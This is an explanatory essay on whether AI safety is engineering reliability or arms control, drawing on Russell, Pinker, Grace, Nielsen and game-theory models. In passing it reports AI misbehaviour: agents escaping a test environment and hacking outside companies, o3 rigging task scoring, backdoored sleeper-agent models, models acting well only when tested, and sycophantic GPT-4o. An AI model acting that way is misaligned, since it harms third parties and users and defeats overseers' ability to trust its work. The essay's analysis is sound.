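# Treating AI safety as engineering reliability rather than arms control

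## Two ways of seeing AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. Companies, governments and researchers broadly agree on that aim but disagree about what kind of problem it is. Some see it as an engineering problem, in which a dangerous AI system is a badly built one and its builder has every reason to build it better. Others see it as closer to arms control, in which each side gives up an advantage only because its rivals give up theirs. The disagreement matters most when a builder, meaning any company or state that decides to develop or release a system, has competitors that refuse to slow down. On the engineering view, the builder should still hold back until its system is sound, while on the arms-control view it has little reason to.

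### What the developers are building

The systems at issue are general-purpose. A single one can write text, produce software and operate a computer. Developers do not program these abilities line by line. They use deep learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, explains as learning from examples. A network of simple processing units works through a very large body of data, and when its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. After enough adjustments the network performs well, though its developers cannot fully predict what it will do. Many of these systems now work as agents, which plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Some developers are aiming at superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Eddie Wu, the head of the Chinese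 company Alibaba, has announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment, as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Training can fail to do this because the feedback doesn't accurately measure the real goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

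Loss of control is the severe case, in which an AI system acts against human intentions in ways people can no longer stop or correct. It would require a system that can evade oversight, tends to do so, and has been given enough access to cause harm. The report judged that systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities, but its evidence stops before December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The incident fell well short of a permanent loss of control, but it harmed both the outside companies and OpenAI.

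Superintelligence would put its builder at much greater risk. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a state might race to build it in the hope of gaining a system that could overwhelm any rival's armed forces. If a system that powerful got out of control, it would threaten the state that built it as much as anyone else.

### A requirement or a concession

A nuclear missile raises problems of both reliability and arms control. Its owner would want to prevent it from going off by accident even if no other country had a missile. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, told MIT News that system safety began as a discipline in the 1950s with America's intercontinental missiles. By contrast, Washington and Moscow each accepted limits on how many missiles to keep under the START treaties because the other did, and each wanted to check that the other was complying.

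In the engineering framing, AI safety resembles protection against accidents. It is a requirement of the product, as strength is of a bridge, a comparison the computer scientist Stuart Russell favours. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes three steps in developing trustworthy AI: specifying how the system should behave, building it, and verifying that it meets the specification. Casper and Mindermann expect competitors to share part of this work, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, because a few bad incidents anywhere could turn people against the technology as a whole. They also report that doubts about reliability and security are holding back the adoption of AI agents. If so, developers who resolve those doubts could sell more.

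The arms-control framing treats AI safety like the size of an arsenal, as something rivals limit on condition that the others do too, usually with ways to check compliance. Aaron Scher, in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, takes the START treaties as a model for rules between the United States and China, since if one side promises to decommission a data centre, the other will want to see it happen. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, argues that any such freeze collapses as soon as one party suspects cheating, because each gives up an advantage on the faith that its rivals are doing the same. Checking may be harder for AI than it was for missiles. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), contributors Jane Vaynman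 and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would have to look deep into a country's military and economic secrets.

If a rival announces that it will not slow down, a builder who thinks like an engineer keeps testing and holds its system back if the tests go badly. This is ordinary good practice, because the rival's decision has not made the system any safer. A builder who thinks in terms of arms control sees holding back alone as a mistake, because without a mutual agreement caution means falling behind for no benefit. People in the industry often take the arms-control view. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in 2026 for an international framework to slow development, and Axios reports that the signatories said no single laboratory was in a position to slow down alone. *Divisions emerge in the tech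 industry* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI also wanted coordination when they spoke in favour of slowing down that September.

Axios calls the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither race. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain the other will hold back has even more to gain by racing. Only a change in the rewards or penalties can keep both from racing. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead presents a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt after the story of hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. In this game, each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races, so reassurance can be enough to keep both from racing.

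The stag hunt is a more hopeful game, but in both games the best reply to a racing rival is to race, so a builder has no reason to hold back alone. One-sided restraint makes sense only if the builder would rather lose than race. Roussel and colleagues, who model a contest between two states, find that this can happen when losing control would be harmful enough. This allows a third position between the two framings, in which a builder holds back out of self-interest and needs neither an engineer's standards nor a treaty. Some writers also combine the framings. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call for the United States to improve safety both on its own and together with others.

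### Reliability and safety

Much of the engineering framing's appeal is that builders want their products to work, but a product that works isn't necessarily safe. Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* defines reliability as the probability that a system does what its designers specified, for a stated time and under stated conditions. Safety is the absence of unacceptable losses, so a system can be reliable without being safe, or the reverse.

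Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced stray signals, as expected. The onboard software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still in the air. Both the legs and the software met their specifications, but the designers had not considered how the two would interact. Making either part more reliable would not have saved the craft.

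Conversely, a machine that breaks down often can be safe if it always fails into a harmless state. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) applies this distinction between reliability and safety to AI. How often a model gives correct outputs is a measure of one component's reliability, whereas safety depends on the whole system of people, software and institutions around it. A model that makes frequent mistakes may do little damage if that system catches them.

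In another of Leveson's cases, a chemical plant can make its product very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Its owner has an obvious reason to repair the production line, but much less reason to repair the leak unless the owner lives nearby or somebody makes the owner pay. Builders do want their products to work, but that incentive covers only part of what people mean by safety.

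The reliability view leaves out deliberate misuse almost entirely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats malicious use separately from malfunctions, and notes that criminal groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations. A system that writes working attack code for a criminal has done exactly what its user asked, and a more reliable version would serve the criminal better. A developer can write refusals into the specification, which makes refusing part of reliability, but the motive for doing so has to come from outside the reliability view, such as from the law, the company's reputation or concern for the victims.

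### What the disagreement turns on

A builder can escape a private hazard by not building, as a factory owner afraid of a boiler explosion can do without a boiler. A shared hazard threatens everyone, no matter whose system fails. Roussel and colleagues put uncontrolled superintelligence in this second class because, unlike nuclear weapons, it would threaten the developer as well as the rival. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers the extreme case. If any superintelligence kills everyone, one reckless country is enough, so the supplement proposes a ban with monitoring and strict enforcement. A shared hazard gives builders a selfish reason to be careful, but a careful builder is still exposed to everyone else's carelessness.

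The value of restraint then depends on the prize, which is what a builder expects to gain by finishing first rather than second. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is on the verge of building superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it stands aside, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one instead, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than loss of control. A state that cares only about its own survival will build, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. But if the United States did not fear Chinese dominance, and China's system were just as likely to go out of control, standing aside would carry a risk of only 2 per cent (10 per cent of 20 per cent), and the United States should wait. In this example, the risk of losing control favours restraint, but the fear of Chinese dominance outweighs it. If China were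 certain to build, waiting would not reduce the risk of losing control, which would stay at 10 per cent.

The arms-control framing assumes that a builder must give up a lot of speed, money or capability to make a system safer. Roussel and colleagues treat safety as a tax on capability, because checks and staged releases take time. Examples from older industries partly support this view. Air traffic controllers could handle more flights by letting aircraft fly closer together, and Leveson points out that the best protections against the accidental detonation of a nuclear bomb also make it less likely to detonate when its owner wants it to. Organisations under pressure do not always make such sacrifices. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) recalls that before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, NASA gave its shuttle staff screensavers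 counting down to a construction deadline, while managers maintained that safety came first. Yet the same paper says that the most cost-effective safety measures often make a design simpler. Some restraints are even worth adopting whatever a rival does. For example, the Australian Institute of International Affairs remarks that a military that lets its own systems escalate a conflict without authorisation endangers itself first.

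This weighing assumes that the builder knows roughly how big the danger is. A bridge engineer can load a steel beam until it breaks and work out a safety margin. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) reports that Leveson doubts anyone can know the probability of an accident in a complex system. Her own methods are designed to find hazards without that number, but the paper leaves open whether they will carry over to AI. Roussel and colleagues need a number for their model, so they assume a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if states race, drawing on surveys of researchers that they admit are very uncertain. A builder who puts the risk at 1 per cent and another who puts it at 30 per cent may make opposite decisions about the same machine, and no accident record for superintelligence exists to show that either is wrong.

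## The view that safety is part of building the machine

People who treat AI safety as engineering tend to make two claims together. The professional claim is that safety is part of the job, so a builder who leaves it out hasn't finished the machine. The commercial claim predicts that builders will include safety without being told to, because unsafe products don't sell. If rivals refuse to slow down, a professional standard still requires the builder to hold back, but a commercial motive lasts only while holding back is profitable.

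Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, has made both claims. He still makes the professional claim, but now wants the law to enforce it.

### Fusion and bridges

*The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014) describes the fear of machines taking over as a religious idea that gets in the way of good engineering. Russell replied on the same website, Edge, with "Of Myths and Moonshine". The title refers to the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as moonshine in September 1933, a day before Leo Szilard had the idea of the nuclear chain reaction.

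Russell argues that a machine can cause harm without being conscious or malevolent. Designers give a system an objective, and the system looks for the actions that best achieve it. If the objective covers only some of the things people care about, the system will often push the rest to extremes, because nothing in the objective prevents this and an extreme value may help a little. For example, a program designed only to run a factory as cheaply as possible will dump waste into a nearby river whenever that saves money, and a more capable program will find more ways to do so. Making machines better at achieving objectives, as most AI research has tried to do, can therefore make the problem worse.

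Russell wanted researchers to aim for machines that are provably aligned with human values, and to see this as an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is of fusion research. A fusion reactor has to keep a gas hotter than the centre of the sun away from its walls. If it can't, the reaction stops, so fusion researchers treat containment as part of building the reactor. Sophos' *Artificial Intelligence expert likens AI dangers to nuclear weapons* reports that Russell, in a 2015 interview with the journal *Science*, urged that AI students learn to think about human values in the way fusion researchers think about containment.

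Stuart Russell remarked in an interview that no one talks about building bridges that don't fall down, since people just call that building bridges. The psychologist Steven Pinker quoted the remark back to him in a debate, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020).

Both comparisons describe how AI developers should treat safety, but they don't show that developers already treat it that way. Fusion researchers have to solve containment because a reactor that can't contain its fuel doesn't run, whereas an AI system can be badly misaligned and still work well enough to sell.

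### Proof before release

Russell (2024), in the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, objected to the phrase "making AI safe" because it suggests that AI systems arrive on their own, like an alien spaceship, and somebody then has to make them safe. Russell argued that builders should make systems that are safe by construction, and that the field would have to become much more like aviation and nuclear power to do so. Engineers can analyse an aircraft because they know what its parts do and how they fit together, but nobody can yet analyse a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in this way.

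One alternative Russell is working on is the assistance game, in which a machine has to serve a person's interests without knowing for certain what they are. If the machine were sure of its objective, being switched off could only get in the way. If it is unsure, a person reaching for the switch is evidence that its plan was bad, so letting the person switch it off serves that person better. Russell says that under certain assumptions one can prove that people will be happy with the result. He also said these systems were still some distance from replacing ChatGPT.

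In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell used air traffic control to explain how engineers can prove something about a machine that operates in the real world. They write a very cautious description of how aircraft can move, such as the range of accelerations they are capable of, and prove that the control program prevents collisions for any movement within that range. The proof holds as long as real aircraft fit the description. He conceded that such a proof might be impossible for a program that can rewrite itself, because nobody can prove a property of every program it could become.

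By 2024 he was asking for proof that a system won't cross certain red lines, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or telling terrorists how to make biological weapons. He had given up asking for proof that a system is safe in general, because "safe" is too vague and depends too much on context. The developer would have to supply the proof before release and build in an off switch as a backup, and computer hardware would refuse to run software without a valid proof. The New World's *Germansplaining* reports that at a conference in Munich he called for a limit on the risk of losing control, like the one people accept for a nuclear meltdown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents crossed the red line against breaking into other computers when they hacked outside companies.

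Companies have told regulators that they can't make confident statements about the safety of their systems, and that if the law requires such statements, China will take over. Russell replies that the companies caused this problem by choosing a technology whose safety nobody can vouch for. He compares them to an aviation industry that gives up on aeroplanes and breeds enormous birds to carry passengers. In every test the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean, so the regulator refuses to certify them, and the breeders lobby to get rid of the regulator.

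In the story, it makes no difference whether a rival is also breeding birds. This is the strongest form of the professional claim, and it gives a builder a reason to stop that doesn't depend on what others have agreed to. But the story also points to a choice that few bridge builders have ever faced. A company that took Russell's advice would have to abandon the method that made it rich and start again with one that isn't ready, while its competitors kept selling.

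Other ways of building safety in are easier for developers to adopt. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) draws on nuclear engineering's move from add-on safety devices to reactors that are safe by design, and proposes making alignment part of the training that gives a model its abilities. The model would read its training texts as if they were lived experience. For instance, a biography of a scientist who faked data would come with a reflection on how one lie led to more and ruined the scientist's legacy. This approach keeps the technology Russell wants to abandon, so it does not offer proofs like his, but a developer could try it without leaving the market.

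Some writers go further and define all of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) objects that this would exclude some work that aims to prevent harm from AI. The claim about professional duty only has to cover what a competent builder is obliged to do, so it doesn't need so broad a definition.

### Engineers who need no warning

Pinker thinks Russell is warning engineers about mistakes they would never make. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019) discusses familiar stories in which an AI told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, or one told to control the water behind a dam floods a town. Pinker says these stories refute themselves because they depend on people brilliant enough to design an all-powerful machine but stupid enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also depend on a machine that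 can rearrange matter but can't understand a simple request. Pinker writes that the ability to choose well between conflicting goals is what intelligence is, not an add-on that engineers might forget to install. In the debate he added that car makers don't just build something that goes as fast as possible, but also put in brakes and a steering wheel.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument on Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024. Jet engines are now so reliable that twin-engine planes can cross oceans, and LeCun credited this to years of work by the engineers who design them. He said that a better jet engine is also a safer one, and that builders will likewise make AI safe in the course of making it useful and controllable.

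Part of Pinker's case has held up. Russell's best-known example of misalignment, which he gave to Quanta Magazine, is a household robot that finds the fridge empty and cooks the cat for the children's dinner. Any leading language model today can identify this as something families don't want. But a system can identify what people want and still do something else. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes rigged the scoring of programming tasks instead of solving them. When METR asked o3 whether the user had intended this, it answered no. If intelligence is defined to include doing what people want, then o3 was unintelligent, but that definition doesn't help anyone build a better model.

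Russell's first reply to Pinker in the debate was that engineers avoid disasters because someone warns them. In nuclear safety, people ask what would happen if the molten sodium in one set of pipes met the water in another, and then design the plant so that it can't. Russell said that trying to solve a safety problem without mentioning it was more like the culture of the party committee at Chernobyl.

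Russell's other reply was about testing, on which Pinker relies heavily. He said that Intel tested the multiplication circuits of its Pentium chip on billions of examples and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. (The fault was actually in division, which doesn't affect the point.) A chip only has to give correct outputs, but testing a powerful AI system means checking what the system and the world will do together, and no test can simulate the whole world. Pinker conceded that he might have overestimated the AI community's common sense, but he still thought the stories of human extinction were too far-fetched to count as ordinary failure modes.

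Pinker points out that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century. He credits both engineers and governments, citing countless regulations as well as better designs. The decline is good evidence that societies learn to make technology safe, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement builders would have made if nobody had forced them.

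### The commercial claim

Russell once expected markets to help a great deal in making AI safe. He told Quanta Magazine that there was "a huge economic incentive to get it right", because people would stop buying robots after just one or two had cooked the cat. On Edge, he listed "solid economic incentives" among the reasons for optimism about aligning machines with human values.

Self-driving cars come closest to a real test of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread gradually and face much the same pressures as earlier technologies. They point out that competition between self-driving car companies did not turn into a race to cut corners. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and Uber sold its self-driving division two years later. In 2023 a driverless car from Cruise,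 a General Motors subsidiary, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously than either, became the market leader.

In this industry, then, caution was an advantage even while rivals were hurrying. But the punishment came from regulators as well as customers. California suspended Cruise's permits after the accident, and the company was in worse trouble because it had not been open with regulators about the dragging. A car crash is also a highly visible failure, because it happens on a public street with an identifiable victim, and everyone can see whose car it was.

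Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, sees the same thing happening with general-purpose AI. His evidence comes from Anthropic's testing program, Petri. One AI model holds realistic conversations with another to try to draw out deception, flattery, sabotage or help with misuse, and a third model scores the results. Rinehart reports that misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with improvements at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, even as models became more capable. He attributes the drop to competition, since companies in a hurry to release new models needed better tools for aligning them.

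This is encouraging, but Rinehart gives no figures. He also notes that Elon Musk's company xAI did not share in the progress, although it faces the same competition as the other three. Something besides competition must have made the difference, perhaps what each company's leaders and staff care about. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, welcomes Petri's scores because they give researchers a number to reduce. But once developers train against a test, a model can improve its score by behaving well only when it is being tested, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise tests. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not last as models grow more powerful.

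Anthropic thinks competition could improve safety, an idea it calls a race to the top. When it published its first safety policy in 2023, it hoped that other laboratories would adopt similar rules and compete to solve safety problems. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Fridman an example in 2024. Anthropic had worked for years on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, before the work had any commercial use. The work attracted researchers, so other companies took it up to avoid losing them.

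This mechanism differs from the one Russell described to Quanta Magazine because the pressure comes from employees rather than customers. It may reach dangers that customers never see, since AI researchers understand the systems better than the people who buy them. But it depends on a small group of people who care about safety and are hard to replace, and companies may need them less as AI takes over more of the research.

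### What customers notice

In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) argues that markets produce safety when product failures harm customers quickly and obviously, as with a toaster that electrocutes its user. Markets do badly when the harm takes years to appear, as with asbestos and cigarettes, or when it falls on other people, as with air pollution.

Early chatbots clearly belonged to the first group. In 2016 Microsoft released one called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had taught it to post racial slurs and deny the Holocaust. Nielsen thinks the embarrassment helped push OpenAI and Anthropic to develop better training methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training steers the model towards the ones they prefer.

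Flattery is harder for the market to correct, because customers notice it but partly like it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's model, and the new version praised users extravagantly and endorsed their bad ideas. People mocked it online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later admitted that it had released the update because users in its trials seemed to prefer it, even though some of its expert testers had felt that something was off. When it replaced GPT-4o that August, so many people missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying subscribers. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found in experiments that people who discussed a quarrel with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering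 model more and were keener to use it again.

Even in aviation, customers will put up with only so much for safety. Nielsen once asked the deputy head of safety at a major airline what single change he would make if he could. He said he would turn the seats to face backwards, which would be very slightly safer, but airlines don't do it because passengers hate it. Nielsen takes this as a sign of strong market demand for safety in aviation, but it also shows that companies selling safety have to provide it in a form their customers like.

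Customers might not notice some failures until it was too late. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained models to write sound computer code when their instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A customer using such a model in 2023 would have had no reason to complain. Nobody has shown that a commercial model has learned anything similar by accident, but if one did, the problem wouldn't show up in sales figures.

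Narayanan and Kapoor also recognise the problem. They contrast self-driving cars with social media, where companies have competed for attention with little regard for the harm their feeds may do. It is easy to blame a car company for a crash but very hard to show that a feed made a particular teenager miserable, and researchers still disagree about whether feeds have such effects at all. Russell made a related point in his debate with Pinker, using an example borrowed from the inventor Danny Hillis. For a century, the fossil fuel industry has given its customers what they paid for while pursuing profit at the expense of the climate, despite early warnings of the danger.

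Customers will sometimes pay to have a safeguard removed. Nielsen describes Evo 2, an Arc Institute model that was trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms and can help design new genetic sequences. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to make it harder to misuse, and as a result it is very bad at designing human viruses. But gene therapy relies on viruses that can enter human cells and evade the immune system, so companies have a legitimate commercial reason to teach the model what its developers left out. They can do this because Arc released the model openly.

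### Safety that comes free with capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to measure how much of what companies call safety they would have got anyway by building better models. They collected the scores of dozens of language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used a statistical method to combine each model's scores into a single number for its general capability. Then they checked how closely that number correlated with the models' scores on tests that researchers had presented as measures of safety.

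Several of the tests measured much the same thing as capability. A popular test of truthfulness and another of moral knowledge each had a correlation with capability of around 0.8, where 1 would mean that the two rankings of the models matched perfectly. A company could therefore raise these scores by making its models bigger and announce progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. But more capable models also tended to know more about things that would help someone make a weapon.

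The models in that study are well out of date, but its method is still a fair test of the commercial claim. LeCun is right that a better machine is a safer one where safety rises with capability, and builders need no persuading there, but where it doesn't rise, someone has to do extra work. The Petri results that Rinehart describes look like more than a by-product of capability, because a model that merely knew more would not necessarily deceive people less. To be sure, one would have to repeat the comparison on current models and measure how much of the improvement remains after controlling for capability.

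Another difficulty is that safety may improve too slowly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that markets and institutions adapt too slowly for safety to take care of itself, though he sees some truth in the idea, since people will demand more safety as they use AI for more important things. Commercial aviation took decades to become as safe as it is, and AI won't have that long. Computer security has also been slow to improve, even though its customers are professionals. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file, had weaknesses. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

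### Nielsen's objection

The worry so far has been that the market will supply too little safety. Nielsen worries instead that the safety it does supply makes AI more useful, which brings in customers and money and so speeds up the development of more dangerous systems.

RLHF is the obvious example. Researchers developed it partly to make AI do what people want. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the same technique in ChatGPT, where it helped create one of the fastest-growing products in history.

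Nielsen doesn't think well-behaved models solve the underlying problem either. A deep understanding of biology can be used to cure people or to kill them. He compares putting guardrails on a powerful AI system to making fire-safe matches. Societies control fire by changing the match's surroundings, with building codes, alarms and fire brigades. He expects similar defences against AI to be slower and more expensive than aligning a model, and there is much less market incentive to fund them.

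The best-known reply comes from Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF at OpenAI. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), he argues that the technique sped up commercial AI only a little, because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. Without it, he argues, people would have underestimated the models, and progress would have been more abrupt once they discovered what the models could do. He adds that RLHF was the simplest method to try, and that researchers needed to get it working before they could study the harder problems it leaves unsolved. Nielsen calls the essay thoughtful but unconvincing. Rinehart, drawing on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, argues more generally that people discover what is safe by trying things and correcting their mistakes, so stopping means giving up the knowledge they would need to manage the danger.

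Christiano's argument is persuasive about RLHF, which was a fairly obvious idea that several groups were pursuing. It is weaker as a general defence because it depends on the speed-up being small. Wildavsky's argument applies only to mistakes that people survive and can learn from. Neither argument shows that Nielsen is wrong about the direction of the effect. A developer that makes its product safer in order to sell more of it is still racing, even if it is also behaving responsibly by the standards of its trade.

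### Acting without a treaty

If the engineering view is right, a builder can start improving safety today, whatever others do. Barak suggests that developers always reserve a fixed and sufficiently large share of their computing power for safety research and monitoring, which they could do without inspectors or promises from rivals. A builder can also give away its safety research. A company that helps a rival avoid an accident loses little, and it gains if the accident would have hurt everyone or turned the public against AI, whereas a country that gave an enemy the plans for its missile defences would weaken itself. Anthropic made Petri freely available in October 2025, so its competitors can use it on their own models. Russell wants a global-scale research institute, and companies that build provably safe AI on the same scale as those building unsafe AI.

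The commercial claim is hard to reconcile with companies sharing their safety methods, because if customers choose the safest product, a company with a better method has a reason to keep it secret. Amodei acknowledged to Fridman that Anthropic loses some of its advantage whenever others copy it, and said the company then has to find something new. If Nielsen is right, sharing a method like RLHF also helps rivals build more capable systems sooner.

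A builder worried about this could share only work that does little to make a model more useful, such as tests for dangerous knowledge or ways of detecting deception. That would help its rivals avoid accidents without helping them compete. But customers are unlikely to pay for such work, because it doesn't improve anything they can see, so the builder would need some other reason to fund it.

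## The view that a builder in danger has selfish reasons to hold back

A superintelligent system might destroy whoever wins the race to build it. By contrast, a company usually survives the collapse of a bridge it built, and a missile threatens its targets more than its owners. A builder that believes superintelligence is this dangerous has a selfish reason to hold back, but whether that reason is strong enough to stop it depends a good deal on what its rivals are doing.

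### Thin ice and wooden horses

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, has argued for years that AI developers have selfish reasons to hold back when they share the danger. In "AI Is Not an Arms Race", a 2023 essay for TIME, Grace compares them to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person thinks that Bob might sprint, and that it would be better to sprint first because Bob would be clumsier. If the ice breaks, they all fall in. In an ordinary arms race one side can get ahead and win, but in AI development the winner may be the AI itself. Whether sprinting is a mistake depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how much one party's precautions protect the others, and how bad it is to come second.

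Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that people can race even when racing is against their interests, so AI companies may have selfish reasons to hold back even though they are racing and say so. She imagines several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do. Each horse may contain treasure or enemy soldiers, and nobody knows which. A city can't learn what is inside the horses from the other cities' hurry, so that hurry is a poor reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

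Grace (2022) had already put the argument into three simple games in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Two players each have ten units of wealth and decide whether to build, which costs one unit. In the first game, the arms race, a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In the second, both players lose everything if anyone builds. In the third, if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance that both lose everything, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The table shows one player's expected gain or loss.

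| | Arms race | Certain ruin | 50% chance of ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |
| Only the rival builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Only this player builds | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma because building is better whatever the rival does. When ruin is certain, holding back is always better, though if the rival builds, holding back saves only the cost of building. With a 50 per cent chance of ruin, the game is a stag hunt, in which each player wants to copy the other. If the rival builds, building gives −6 and holding back gives −10. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 0 and building gives −1.

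With these payoffs, a player has a selfish reason to hold back alongside a restrained rival once the chance of ruin passes 45 per cent, but to hold back alone only once it passes 90 per cent. Grace made the numbers up, and notes that extinction is far more than ten times as bad as the cost of the research. If extinction is a hundred times worse than the game assumes, mutual restraint makes sense even when the chance of ruin is only about 1 per cent. The threshold for holding back alone stays at 90 per cent, because once the rival builds, both players face the same danger whether or not the other player builds too.

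Grace thinks stopping together may be easier than people assume. People everywhere avoid eating sand without a treaty, because hardly anyone would gain by eating it. If building a dangerous AI is just as bad for the builder, spreading good information could be enough to prevent it. She also points out that countries have held back from technologies that offer some benefit. Hardly any country has pursued human cloning or genetic engineering, and when someone in China edited the genes of babies, he went to prison.

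These examples show that useful technology can be stopped, but AI is a harder case. Eating sand is immediately unpleasant, whereas AI systems have been useful and profitable so far, so a builder would have to stop based on a prediction. A country that forgoes cloning also doesn't expect a rival to use the technology to conquer it.

### Superiority without security

Armed forces have more experience than most builders of owning things that could kill them. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, considered what this means for AI and synthetic biology in *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Washington think tank CNAS. He expected the American national security establishment to lose control of its own creations "on a number of occasions". New military technologies are complex and opaque, and they interact in ways their designers don't foresee.

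Deterrence, the usual reason given for staying ahead of other countries, works only on people who are deciding whether to attack, so it can't prevent an accident. Being first may even make accidents more likely, because new technology spreads quickly, often to countries that spend less on safety. Danzig also put little faith in keeping a human in the loop, meaning a person who supervises the machine and can overrule it. Breaking Defense's *Why a Human in the Loop Can't Control AI* (2018) illustrates the problem with an Air France crash, in which the autopilot switched itself off and the pilot didn't know what to do next. Danzig's example of a system escaping its operators' control was the start of the First World War.

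Danzig accepted that the United States would go on seeking superiority. In his report, he recommended that the military plan for accidents and design systems that do less harm when they fail. Both are worth doing whatever an enemy does, since the military's own people work beside its machines. He also recommended that the United States help its opponents control their technology. Few people would offer an enemy such help with an ordinary weapon, but a germ or a computer virus that an opponent releases by mistake could spread to America.

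This is a selfish argument for spending money on safety, but Danzig stopped well short of telling the military not to build. A country can survive most military accidents, so it has a selfish reason not to build only when the possible accident is one it might not survive.

### The Manhattan trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman reach this view by accepting, for the sake of argument, the assumptions of people who want America to race to superintelligence through a crash programme modelled on the one that built the atomic bomb. Those assumptions are that the first state with superintelligence could defeat any other, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They take no position on how likely a superintelligent system is to escape control.

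A decisive advantage would have to arrive suddenly, before rivals could catch up or step in. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a country that can still retaliate isn't beaten. China would therefore have good reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the work was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war small. The United States might avoid this if China didn't realise what was at stake, but then there would be no race to win. It might try to keep the project secret, but a project that size is hard to hide. China might also choose not to attack because it expected to win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spare time for safety. Security good enough to stop Chinese spies from stealing the research would protect America's lead but give China more reason to attack.

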